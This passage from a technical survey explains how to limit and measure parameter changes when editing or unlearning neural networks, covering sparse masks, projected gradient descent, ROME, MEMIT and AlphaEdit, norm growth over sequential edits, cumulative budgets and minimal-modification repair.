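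Which weights a method edits depends on its goal. Unlearning methods such as SalUn have to change the model's answers on the forget set, so they edit the weights most relevant to those answers, where a small step has the greatest effect. TaLoS is designed to preserve the model's answers outside the task being learned, so it edits weights that individually have little influence. These make up between 1% and 10% of the model, and together they have enough influence for the model to learn the task.

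Confining an update to a few chosen parameters is likely to increase its distance from the original weights. Suppose an edit has to raise an output by 1 using 100 weights. If the output rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in any one weight, each weight has to move by 0.1, and the L2 distance is 1. If the output rises by only 0.001 per unit, each weight has to move by 10, and the distance is 100. Two edits with the same count budget can therefore need very different distance budgets.

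Iurada and colleagues tested how far they could reduce accuracy on a target task while keeping at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task. TaLoS lowered an image classifier's average accuracy from 47.7% to 11.0% on the target tasks and from 63.3% to 60.7% on the control task. LoTA, a method that selects task-specific weights, lowered target accuracy only to 21.1%, with similar accuracy on the control task. TaLoS's advantage was smaller for language models. In the largest one, TaLoS lowered target accuracy from 51.7% to 37.2%, while LoTA lowered it to 44.3%.

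### Sparse Token Embedding Unlearning, step by step

Word counts can also provide a score. Ait Hou and colleagues use them in Sparse Token Embedding Unlearning (STEU), their method for stopping a clinical classifier from predicting one disease. In their example, a hospital discovers that its heart attack labels came from an unreliable coding process. It wants the model to stop predicting heart attacks but keep predicting pneumonia and diabetes as before.

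The main model, BioClinicalBERT, has 108.3 million parameters. It reads a hospital discharge summary and gives a separate probability for each of six disease categories, since a patient can have diseases in several categories. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers. Twelve encoder layers then combine the embeddings into a single list of 768 numbers, and the output layer turns that list into the six probabilities.

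#### Selecting the tokens

STEU gives each token t the score

score(t) = log₂ [P(t | forget) / P(t | all)] × log(1 + n(t)),

where P(t | forget) is the token's share of the text in notes about the disease, P(t | all) is its share of all the text, and n(t) is the number of times it appears in notes about the disease. The first factor measures how specific the token is to the disease, and the second gives less weight to rare tokens.

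Suppose a token appears 1,000 times in the notes about the disease, making up 0.4% of their text and 0.1% of all the text. Its score is log₂ 4 × log 1,001, or about 13.8 if the second logarithm is natural. A token with the same fourfold ratio that appears three times in those notes scores about 2.8. A word such as "patient", which is about equally common in all the notes, scores close to zero. Ait Hou and colleagues exclude tokens below a minimum frequency and select the 256 with the highest scores.

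#### Masking the gradient

They freeze all the encoder layers and apply a gradient mask to the embedding matrix, which lets only the 256 selected rows change. They also leave the output layer trainable. It has 768 weights and one bias, a number added to the weighted sum, for each of the six diseases. The budget is therefore

- 256 × 768 = 196,608 embedding values
- 6 × 768 + 6 = 4,614 output-layer parameters
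- 201,222 in all, or 0.19% of the model.

#### Training with a two-part loss

Each step uses one batch of notes about the disease and one batch of other notes. The loss is

L = λ₁ × L_forget + λ₂ × L_utility.

For the forget loss, Ait Hou and colleagues change the disease's label to zero in the first batch and train the model to match the altered labels. For the utility loss, they compare the new model's probabilities with the original model's on the second batch, for the other five diseases only.

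#### Results

They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The forget F1 should be close to zero, and the retain F1, averaged over the other five diseases, should stay high. The three methods they compared with STEU all update the last three encoder layers and the output layer, which together contain 19.6% of the model's parameters.

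| Method | Editable parameters | Forget F1 | Retain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct suppression | 21.3 million | 0.0000 | 0.4912 |
| Influence-weighted unlearning | 21.3 million | 0.0000 | 0.3228 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 million | 0.0000 | 0.3127 |
| STEU | 201,222 | 0.0004 | 0.4766 |
| STEU, 256 embeddings only | 196,608 | 0.2763 | 0.4398 |
| STEU, 1,024 embeddings only | 786,432 | 0.2766 | 0.4394 |

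Direct suppression, which also trains the model to give the disease a label of zero, did slightly better than STEU on both scores but had about 106 times as many editable parameters. The last two rows show that STEU depends on the output layer. With the embeddings alone, the forget F1 stayed at about 0.28, and editing four times as many tokens made no difference. Adding the output layer's 4,614 parameters brought the score almost to zero.

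The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from a single training run, and the paper gives two different sets of results for the same model and dataset. STEU has a forget F1 of 0.0004 and a retain F1 of 0.4766 in the comparison of methods, but 0.0000 and 0.5038 in the results across several datasets. The two retain scores differ by 0.027, nearly twice the gap between STEU and direct suppression, so the ranking of those two methods could easily change.

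Some of the tests on other datasets were also easy to pass. One model had a forget F1 of only 0.0285 before the edit, so there was little to suppress. Another scored below 0.1 on the diseases it was supposed to retain, so it had little performance to lose. The most convincing result is for BioClinicalBERT on intensive-care notes, where the forget F1 fell from 0.9669 to 0.0043 while the retain F1 fell only from 0.9434 to 0.9417.

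### Silencing a class with one parameter

A much smaller edit could achieve the same scores. This argument is the present author's own, and Ait Hou and colleagues did not test it. The classifier calculates the probability of a disease as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of 768 numbers from the encoder, w is the disease's list of output weights and b is its bias. If an editor subtracts 1,000 from b, the probability is practically zero for every note. The other five diseases have their own weights and biases, so their probabilities stay exactly the same. The forget F1 is zero, the retain F1 does not fall at all, and the editor has changed one parameter out of 108.3 million.

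The edit hasn't removed any information. The encoder produces the same numbers as before for a note about a heart attack, and w·h ranks the notes in the same order. Anyone who can change the model's parameters can restore the predictions by adding 1,000 to the bias. This edit would still do better than STEU on both F1 scores while changing far fewer parameters, so the number of changed parameters can't be used to tell whether a class has been forgotten or only hidden.

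STEU's own budget allows this edit, because the bias is one of the 4,614 trainable parameters in the output layer. Training also encourages it, because lowering the bias reduces the forget loss without changing the utility loss, which doesn't cover the forgotten disease. In a classifier with separate outputs, changing one disease's bias can't disturb predictions for related diseases, although Ait Hou and colleagues argue that changing only the output layer would. Their comparison of different budgets doesn't include a test with only the output layer trainable, which would show how much the embeddings contribute.

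This matters less if the hospital only wants the predictions to stop. Ait Hou and colleagues define success as stopping the predictions, and they state that STEU does not guarantee the removal of any training example's influence.

### Information left behind by larger edits

A larger count budget doesn't solve the problem. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) examined how much information remained after SalUn edits that could change half of a model. They made an image classifier forget each of ten classes in turn, and compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size, a mask based on Fisher values, and no mask. They kept the loss, learning rate and amount of training the same each time.

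None of the edited models gave a forgotten class as its answer. The researchers then took the internal numbers that each model produced just before its output layer and averaged them over five images from each class, including the forgotten one. This let them classify a new image by finding the class with the closest average.

| Weights that could change | New images of the forgotten class identified |
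|---|---|
| Half with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2% |
| Half with the highest Fisher values | 93.4% |
| Random half | 93.9% |
| All | 93.6% |
| Model retrained without the class | 41.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% |

The choice of mask made almost no difference, and all four edits left the class much easier to recover than retraining did. Habbati and colleagues attribute the similarity between masks to the gradient. About 92% of its squared size was in the later layers before they applied any mask, so every mask left most of the change in the same part of the network.

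SalUn's masks also depended little on the particular class. When masks for two different classes were compared, about 40% of the weights in at least one mask were in both, compared with 33% expected for two random masks. The overlap was just as large when one mask came from the retain set. On a second dataset with a hundred classes, even retraining left the classes about as easy to recover as the edits did, so the test in the table could not distinguish the methods.

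Fan and colleagues had found that the mask did matter when they made an image generator forget a class. With a random mask, the generator produced noisy pictures and drew other classes badly. The two findings are compatible because Fan and colleagues judged the quality of generated images, whereas Habbati and colleagues measured the information left inside a classifier. A good mask may protect other abilities without removing more of the targeted information.

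### Does it matter which parameters change?

Where an edit is made can greatly affect how well it corrects an error, as Li and colleagues showed with HypoLoop on the fluid-flow model. With the first language model as planner, the fixed choice spread 7,617 editable weights across three of the network's later layers. The better plan put the same number in one early layer, and the error fell by 59%, from 0.040 to 0.017. With the second planner, the budget was 8,192 weights, and the error fell by 48%, from 0.031 to 0.016.

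The benefit was much smaller on an optimisation problem, where moving the budget reduced the error by only 6% and 5%. Li and colleagues also compared a version of HypoLoop that could choose weights anywhere in the model with one restricted to a fixed group. The version with the free choice did worse with both planners on a chemistry task, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat.

#### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

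Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the intuition that a fact should be corrected by editing the part of the model that stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and located each fact by causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned a probability of 92% to "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. They then restored the original internal numbers in a few layers at a time. If the probability recovered, those layers carried information about the fact.

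They then used ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-1 change to one weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one at different layers. The strength of the tracing result was almost unrelated to the edit's success. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

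Location still mattered, but knowing where the model stored a fact didn't help to choose where to edit. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, because edits at each of the other layers Hase and colleagues tested had an average success score above 96%. They also tried a version of the task designed to match causal tracing as closely as possible. The tracing results then had some predictive value, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better.

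Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* They used two language models and 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, a tenth of which formed the forget set. When they restricted unlearning to 10% of certain weights, choosing those weights at random balanced forgetting and retention better than three published selection methods did. In one model, random selection scored 0.582, and the three methods scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

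The published methods might have chosen the wrong weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the retain set, then on the forget set with only a randomly chosen 10% of the weights editable, so everything the model learned from the forget set had to be in those weights. They then tried unlearning in that region and, separately, in a different region of the same size. For four unlearning methods and both models, they found no statistically significant difference between the two regions.

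Lee and colleagues conclude from scores on the models' outputs that effective unlearning doesn't require changes to one particular set of parameters. But when they edited the other region, the weights that had learned the forget set stayed frozen. The edit must have counteracted those weights, and reversing it would bring the old answers back. As with the one-bias edit, a model can get good scores on its outputs while still storing all the information.

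#### Editing the weights that hold the data

Later work tested whether editing the right weights makes forgetting more durable. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained language models on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in a different 5% of the weights they had set aside. They then tried to remove three of the groups' details with existing unlearning methods.

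Each method's targeting was scored as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the correct region showed more sign of editing than one from elsewhere. Random targeting would score 0.5. The best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from the smaller model, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method that was given the correct mask scored 0.915.

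The researchers next fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten email addresses up to 200 times each. The method with the correct mask leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and two methods that estimate where the information is stored leaked many. But for phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the correct-mask method did. SimNPO and the correct-mask method also use different losses, so the location of the edits may not explain the whole difference in the email results.

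Other studies suggest that location affects how thoroughly an edit removes information. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified lists of parameters that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these parameters, but directly removing them eliminated the knowledge and made the models harder to attack. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that an edit's robustness depended strongly on the method used to choose which components to change. The choice of layers can also affect whether unlearning survives quantisation.

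These results reconcile much of the evidence. Many different sets of parameters can change a model's answers, but an edit that leaves the stored information in place is easier to undo. A count budget limits how many parameters can change, but not which ones. An editor normally can't obtain the correct mask that Boglioni and colleagues used, because ordinary training doesn't keep each person's data in known weights. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to specific parameters from the start.

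## How can the distance moved be limited?

A mask doesn't limit how far the chosen weights can move. To limit the distance, an editor can pull the parameters back whenever training moves them too far from their original values, or directly calculate the smallest change that produces the desired result.

### Pulling the parameters back

Projected gradient descent adds one operation to ordinary training. After each step, the program checks whether the parameters have left a permitted region around θ₀. If they have, it moves them to the nearest point inside. An L2 limit makes the region a ball, and the program shrinks the whole update to fit:

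δ → δ × min(B / ‖δ‖₂, 1).

An L∞ limit makes the region a box, and the program cuts back each change separately:

δᵢ → min(max(δᵢ, −B), B).

Suppose a step leaves two weights 0.12 and 0.05 above their original values, a distance of 0.13, and the limit is 0.1. Projecting onto the ball shrinks the changes to about 0.092 and 0.038. Projecting onto the box cuts the first to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. An editor could also train without the limit and project once at the end. The final model would meet the limit, but training could no longer make up for what the projection removed.

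Zhu and colleagues tested the method on BERT-Base, an early language model with 110 million parameters that fills in missing words. They first trained it on 34,039 facts from Wikipedia, which brought its accuracy on them to 50.5%. They then changed the answers to 32 of the facts, for instance by giving a dancer from Sydney a different birthplace, and trained only the last layer on sentences with the new answers. The test questions were worded differently from those sentences.

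| Training of the last layer | Accuracy on the 32 changed facts | Accuracy on the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| L∞ limit | 77.8% | 43.4% |
| L∞ limit, with other facts mixed into the training | 74.3% | 46.5% |

The limit lowered accuracy on the changed facts by about five percentage points but preserved most of the other facts. An L∞ limit gave more stable results than an L2 limit, and an approximate Fisher-weighted distance did no better.

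The results depend heavily on B. In another test, Zhu and colleagues edited the first layer of a BERT-Base model that had not had the extra training on facts and had a starting accuracy of 28.9%.

| Largest change allowed per weight | Changed facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |

The researchers chose the limit after seeing the results, picking the one that gave the highest average of the two accuracies. The best trade-off also gets worse as the number of edits grows. When they used the extra training to change 512 facts, accuracy on the other facts was at most 21.1% in the three layers they compared.

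### The smallest change that stores a fact

An editor can calculate the smallest change to a single weight matrix without any training steps. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats certain matrices in a language model as stores that map keys to values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle. Multiplying k by the matrix W gives the value Wk, another list of numbers that carries information about the subject, such as its city.

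To make the matrix return a new value v for k, the editor needs a change Δ with

(W + Δ)k = v, or equivalently Δk = v − Wk.

Call the right-hand side r, for the gap between the wanted value and the current one. Each row of Δ, multiplied by k, has to give the matching entry of r. Any part of the row at right angles to k contributes nothing to that product and only makes the row longer. The shortest possible row is therefore a multiple of k, and the multiple has to be rᵢ / kᵀk, where kᵀk is the squared length of k. Stacking the rows gives

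Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / kᵀk.

The smallest change, by L2 size, that makes a weight matrix W return v for the input k adds a multiple of k to each row, so the change has rank 1. Its L2 size is the length of r = v − Wk divided by the length of k. If the budget is smaller than that, changing W alone cannot make it return v for k.

Take a matrix with two rows and two columns that returns every key unchanged:

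W = [1 0; 0 1], k = (1, 0), v = (0, 1),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The gap is r = (−1, 1), and the formula gives

Δ = [−1 0; 1 0], W + Δ = [0 0; 1 1].

The new matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), because that key is at right angles to k. But the key (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between them, used to return itself and now returns (0, √2). Its value has moved by a distance of 1. In general, the edit shifts the value for another key q by

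r × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk),

so the side effects depend on how far the other keys overlap with k. If the model represents the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower by similar keys, moving one will tend to move the other.

### Protecting the keys in common use

The smallest change treats all keys alike, although some come up far more often than others. ROME, the editing method that Meng, Bau and colleagues built on this formula, instead minimises the average squared shift in the values of common keys. It uses a table C, the average of qqᵀ over keys collected from Wikipedia text. The average squared shift is the sum of dCdᵀ over the rows d of Δ, and minimising it while keeping Δk = r gives

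Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If C is the identity matrix, this is the earlier formula. Otherwise, C⁻¹ turns the edit away from the directions that common keys use.

Suppose that in the example 90% of the keys are (1, 1)/√2 and the other 10% are (1, −1)/√2. Then C = [0.5 0.4; 0.4 0.5], and the edit becomes [−1 0.8; 1 −0.8]. It still sends k to v, but the shift falls from 1 to 0.2 for the common key and rises from 1 to 1.8 for the rare one. The weighted edit changes outputs less on average, reducing the average squared shift from 1 to 0.36, but it moves the weights further, increasing the L2 size of the update from 1.41 to 1.81.

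ROME also has to choose k and v. It averages the subject's key over a set of short random texts placed before the name to get k, then searches for a v that makes the model give the new answer. A KL penalty on prompts such as "Space Needle is a" discourages values that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is. The formula finds the best change for this v, but a different v might produce the same answer with a smaller change.

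Meng, Bau and colleagues compared ROME with limited fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted 7,500 false facts, testing one at a time. The first two columns show how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one. The third shows how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects.

| Method | New answer | New answer, question reworded | Similar subjects unaffected |
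|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same with an L∞ limit | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The L∞ limit kept edits from changing the model's answers about similar subjects, but about half of the edits failed when the question was reworded. ROME did better on both tests without a fixed limit on distance, so the direction of a change can matter more than a limit on its size.

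### Many facts, several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the gaps between wanted and current values in a matrix R. The update is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹, with C₀ = λC.

ROME requires the edited layer to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new keys together, so it can store the new facts less exactly in order to disturb the old ones less. In the two-by-two example with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT would send k to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target. A larger λ gives the old keys more weight, and a typical value is 15,000.

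MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, because Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues expected smaller changes to be more robust. In GPT-J it edits six layers, starting with the lowest, and each supplies roughly an equal share of the change. If editing one layer alone would need an update of size 1, and the keys are equally long in all six, each layer needs an update of about 1/6. The combined L2 distance is then √(6 × 1/36), or about 0.41. Spreading the edit therefore uses less of a distance budget but more of a count budget, since editing six matrices may change six times as many weights.

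After Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one operation, the model correctly answered 96.7% of questions about those facts and 89.7% of reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, falling from 27.0% to 26.6%.

### Using only the free directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to leave the values of preserved keys exactly as they were. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions orthogonal to all of them, called the null space. It then builds a matrix P that removes everything outside those directions. For any preserved key q, Pq = 0, so the update ΔP does not change q's value.

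If (1, 1)/√2 is the only preserved key in the example, the only free direction is (1, −1)/√2. The edit that sends k to v using only this direction is [−1 1; 1 −1]. This edit doesn't change the preserved key's value, but its L2 size is 2. The three edits compare as follows.

| Edit | L2 size | Shift for (1, 1)/√2 | Shift for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted by common keys | 1.81 | 0.2 | 1.13 |
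| Free direction only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

Edits that disturb the common key less move the weights further, so a distance budget of 1.5 would permit only the edit that disturbs that key most. If (0, 1) were also a preserved key, no edit could work because no free direction would be left.

AlphaEdit's full formula is

Δ = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Here Kₚ holds the keys from earlier edits, so that new edits disturb them less, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update. The formula no longer includes C₀ because P already protects the old keys. The protection is only approximate in practice, because real keys use almost every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in the preserved keys' combined table, which measures how much those keys use it, is below 0.01. The protection also doesn't cover facts outside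 the sample.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to the open model Llama 3 8B. On a set of false facts, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases after AlphaEdit and 65.7% after MEMIT. For similar subjects, it preferred the true answer in 67.9% of cases after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT, down from 89.5% before editing. On GPT-J, MEMIT inserted new answers almost as well as AlphaEdit, reaching 98.6%.

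### What happens after thousands of edits

Edits that each stay within a limit can still add up to a large change. If each edit moves the weights by 0.1, a thousand edits in the same direction move them by 100. If the edits are all at right angles to one another, the total distance is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. A thousand rank-1 edits can also add up to an update of rank 1,000.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J 10,000 times in a row. Afterward, the model correctly answered only 21.0% of the questions it had been edited to answer, down from 26.4% before any editing. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

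Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured the L1 norm of the edited matrix as they made up to 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. By the end, the norm had grown by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. This norm isn't the matrix's distance from the original, but the weights must have moved at least as far as the norm grew. Weights can also move a long way with little change in the norm. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the norm by at most 0.27%, which does not show that the weights stayed close to their old values. In the two-by-two example, the smallest edit has an L1 size of 2, yet the matrix's L1 norm is 2 both before and after.

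As the edits accumulated, the models also got worse at question answering, summarisation, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To limit this, Xu and colleagues keep only the entries of each new value that matter most for the new fact and set the rest to zero. They report that this preserved over 70% of these general abilities, but performance still declined after many edits.

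AlphaEdit also fails after enough edits. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B Instruct one fact at a time. AlphaEdit's success rate on real-world facts was 93% after 1,000 edits, 62% after 1,500 and 32% after 2,000. Fang and colleagues had reported 94.5% after 2,000 edits on the same kind of facts. The number of facts per update may explain part of the difference, because in a separate test with four facts at a time, AlphaEdit's success rate was still 68% after 2,000 edits.

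Liu, Sun and colleagues developed NMKE, which adds a mask to AlphaEdit's update so that the update changes only the neurons most relevant to the new fact. They compared the two methods on the edited facts and on standard tests of general ability.

| Measure | AlphaEdit, 3,000 edits | AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | NMKE, 3,000 edits | NMKE, 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that succeeded | 17% | 2% | 92% | 86% |
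| Unrelated answers preserved | 2% | 0% | 68% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice exams | 26% | 27% | 59% | 53% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Programming | 0% | 0% | 26% | 24% |

The exam questions have four options, so AlphaEdit's scores on them are close to what guessing would give. In one of the edited layers, the average L2 change was 1.29 with AlphaEdit and 0.60 with NMKE. The mask delayed the damage, but NMKE still lost more than a third of its mathematics score between 3,000 and 5,000 edits.

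### Why the norm keeps growing

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the growth to a feedback loop. The basic rank-1 edit replaces the part of the matrix that responds to k and leaves the rest alone. The squared L2 norm of the matrix therefore changes by

(‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. A larger matrix produces longer values, and the search for the next new value starts from the existing one, so the new values get longer too. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that this makes the matrix's norm grow roughly exponentially in Llama 3 and GPT-J. If each edit raised the squared norm by 0.1%, the squared norm would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000.

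Limiting the size of each edit doesn't necessarily stop the loop. With a key of length 1, stretching a value from length 1 to 2 or from 100 to 101 is an edit of size 1, but the first adds 3 to the squared norm and the second adds 201.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead fix the length of every new value. They make trial edits to the original model, calculate the typical length τ of the new values, and rescale every later value to that length:

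v → τ × v / ‖v‖.

Under their assumptions, the norm then stays bounded however many edits follow. They tested this by making 20,877 edits to Llama 3, one at a time. The model preferred the new answer in 98.0% of cases, compared with 51.0% for MEMIT, which is roughly chance. Keeping the norm bounded prevented a collapse, but the edits still did a good deal of damage. Similar subjects were unaffected in only 60.4% of cases, down from 89.8% in the unedited model.

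*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines how to keep successive edits from interfering with one another. It finds that normalising the data behind each edit and penalising the update's size together keep the updates bounded and make each nearly perpendicular to the one before. Without the normalisation, the updates shrank almost to nothing and the model failed to learn the facts. Perpendicular updates interfere less, but the total distance moved still grows. If 20,000 updates of size 0.1 were all perpendicular to one another, they would move the weights by about 14.

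#### Equal distances, unequal damage

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, added random changes of equal L2 size to matrices in Llama 3. Changes to the strongest input directions, those with the largest singular values, sharply reduced the model's general language ability, while changes to the weakest had little or no effect.

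They also made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Performance was stable in the early rounds, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. Meanwhile, the matrix's strongest directions turned nearly at right angles to the original ones. An overall measure of this drift fell sharply only after about round 15, so it would have been a poor early warning. Zhang and colleagues' remedy removes the part of each update that touches the strongest directions of the original matrix. With this filter, MEMIT still had a success rate of 83.5% after 10,000 edits on a set of real-world facts.

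### A budget for the whole sequence

Since small edits can add up to a large change, a parameter-change budget needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit on each edit. If θₜ is the model after edit t, the two limits are

size(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) ≤ b and size(θₜ − θ₀) ≤ B.

The second limit is always measured from the same checkpoint, θ₀. If the operator measures from the latest version instead, the allowance resets with every edit, and a model can move any distance without breaking the rule. The remedy from Liu, Zhu and colleagues also uses a fixed reference, taking the length of its values from the original model. The remedy from Zhang and colleagues likewise takes its protected directions from the original matrix.

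Measuring only the net distance from θ₀ can miss edits that cancel out. If an operator makes an edit and later reverses it, the distance returns to zero, although for a time users had a different model. Adding up the sizes of all the edits records this history:

path length = Σ size(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

An auditor can calculate the net distance from two checkpoints, but needs every intermediate version, or a trustworthy log, to calculate the path length. The net distance can't exceed the path length in any of the norms. So an operator who logs the size of every edit can show that the model is within B of θ₀ without comparing the two, provided the logged sizes add up to no more than B.

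Enforcing the cumulative limit by projection can weaken earlier edits once the budget runs out. Suppose a new edit takes the model 11% beyond an L2 limit. Projecting back onto the L2 ball shrinks the total change from the original weights by about a tenth, including the changes made by earlier edits, so some old corrections may stop working. A box limit reduces only the weight changes that exceed it, but earlier corrections may depend on those changes too.

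The operator could instead go back to θ₀ and make all the corrections that are still needed in one batch. If the marathon record has changed three times, the batch needs to include only the latest holder. Results for MEMIT suggest that batching can work much better than editing in sequence. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once with 96.7% success, whereas Liu, Sun and colleagues found that MEMIT's success rate on GPT-2 XL fell from 81% after 100 single edits to 5% after 500. The models differ, so the comparison is only rough. A large enough batch can also exceed B, and the operator then has to drop some corrections, raise the limit openly or replace the reference model.

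## Can a correction be proved to be the smallest that works?

Before raising a limit, an operator would want to know whether a smaller edit could have made the same corrections. Training can't settle this, because a failed search doesn't show that no smaller edit exists. For some corrections, a calculation can. The minimal modification problem makes the correction compulsory and minimises the size of the edit:

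minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to the network with parameters θ₀ + δ meeting the requirement on every input in S.

S is either a list of inputs or a region containing infinitely many inputs, and the requirement might be that the correct label gets the highest score. If the smallest edit that meets the requirement is larger than the budget B, no edit within the budget can make the correction. The rank-one formula solves a version of this problem for one matrix and one stored value, but here the requirement applies to the network's final answer.

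### The last layer is the easy case

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a toy network. It has one input, two chains of ReLU neurons and two output scores, and it chooses the class with the higher score. The upper chain multiplies the input by 1, 0.01 and 1,000, and the lower chain multiplies it by 1, 100 and 0.01. An input of 1 therefore reaches the last layer as p = 10 and q = 1, and the scores are

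s₁ = p + q = 11 and s₂ = −p − q = −11.

The network chooses class 1. Suppose the right answer is class 2, and s₂ has to be at least 0.1 higher than s₁. The edit must then shift the difference between the scores by at least 22.1.

An edit to only the last layer does not affect p and q. Changing a weight on p by 1 shifts a score by 10, while changing a weight on q by 1 shifts it by 1, so the smallest edit under L1 changes only one weight on p. Lowering that weight in s₁ from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21, gives scores of −11.1 and −11. No smaller change to the last layer can work, because each unit of change shifts the difference between the scores by at most 10.

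Which edit is smallest depends on the norm. Under L∞, the smallest edit that works changes all four last-layer weights by about 1.005, giving it an L1 size of 4.02.

The same reasoning works for a last layer with thousands of weights and a long list of inputs. The scores are linear in the last layer's weights, so each requirement is a linear inequality. The editor can express the L1 size linearly by adding a variable tᵢ for each weight, requiring −tᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ tᵢ, and minimising the sum of the tᵢ. For L∞, one shared t replaces them all. The result is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly, either finding the minimum or proving that no change to that layer works. No change works if, for example, two inputs need different labels but reach the last layer as identical numbers.

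### Why earlier layers are harder

Changing a weight in an earlier layer can switch later neurons on or off. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) gives an example that amounts to a neuron computing ReLU(wx − 1). Raising w from 1 to 2 makes the output rise twice as fast but also moves the point where the neuron switches on from x = 1 to x = 0.5. A layer of 20 such neurons has more than a million possible on-off patterns, and a search for the smallest edit may have to consider many of them. Finding the smallest change to even one earlier layer is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Editing several layers at once adds another difficulty, because the changes multiply one another.

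Refaeli and Katz's tool, 3M-DNN, splits the network in two at a chosen layer. It tries new values for that layer, finds the smallest one-layer change in each half that fits those values, and repeats with other values until time runs out. In the toy network, it can set the 0.01 in the upper chain to zero, which makes p = 0, and raise the weight on q in s₂ from −1 to 1.1. The scores become 1 and 1.1, and the total change is 0.01 + 2.1 = 2.11.

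Refaeli and Katz conclude that changing two layers can require less total change than changing one. They add that 2.11 may not be the overall minimum, and by the present author's calculation, an edit of size 2.02 also works. It sets the 0.01 in the lower chain to zero, which makes q = 0, and lowers the weight on p in s₁ from 1 to −1.01, giving scores of −10.1 and −10. Every possible fix must be larger than 2, because the last layer has to overcome a difference of 2p + 2q, p and q can't be negative, and each unit of change in that layer shifts the difference by at most the larger of p and q.

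Refaeli and Katz prefer the smaller edit because they expect it to affect the network's behaviour less, but in their example the edits of size 2.21, 2.11 and 2.02 all change the same decisions. The toy network has no biases, so doubling a positive input doubles every number inside it. Each edit therefore moves every positive input from class 1 to class 2, and for negative inputs both scores stay at zero.

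### From single inputs to whole regions

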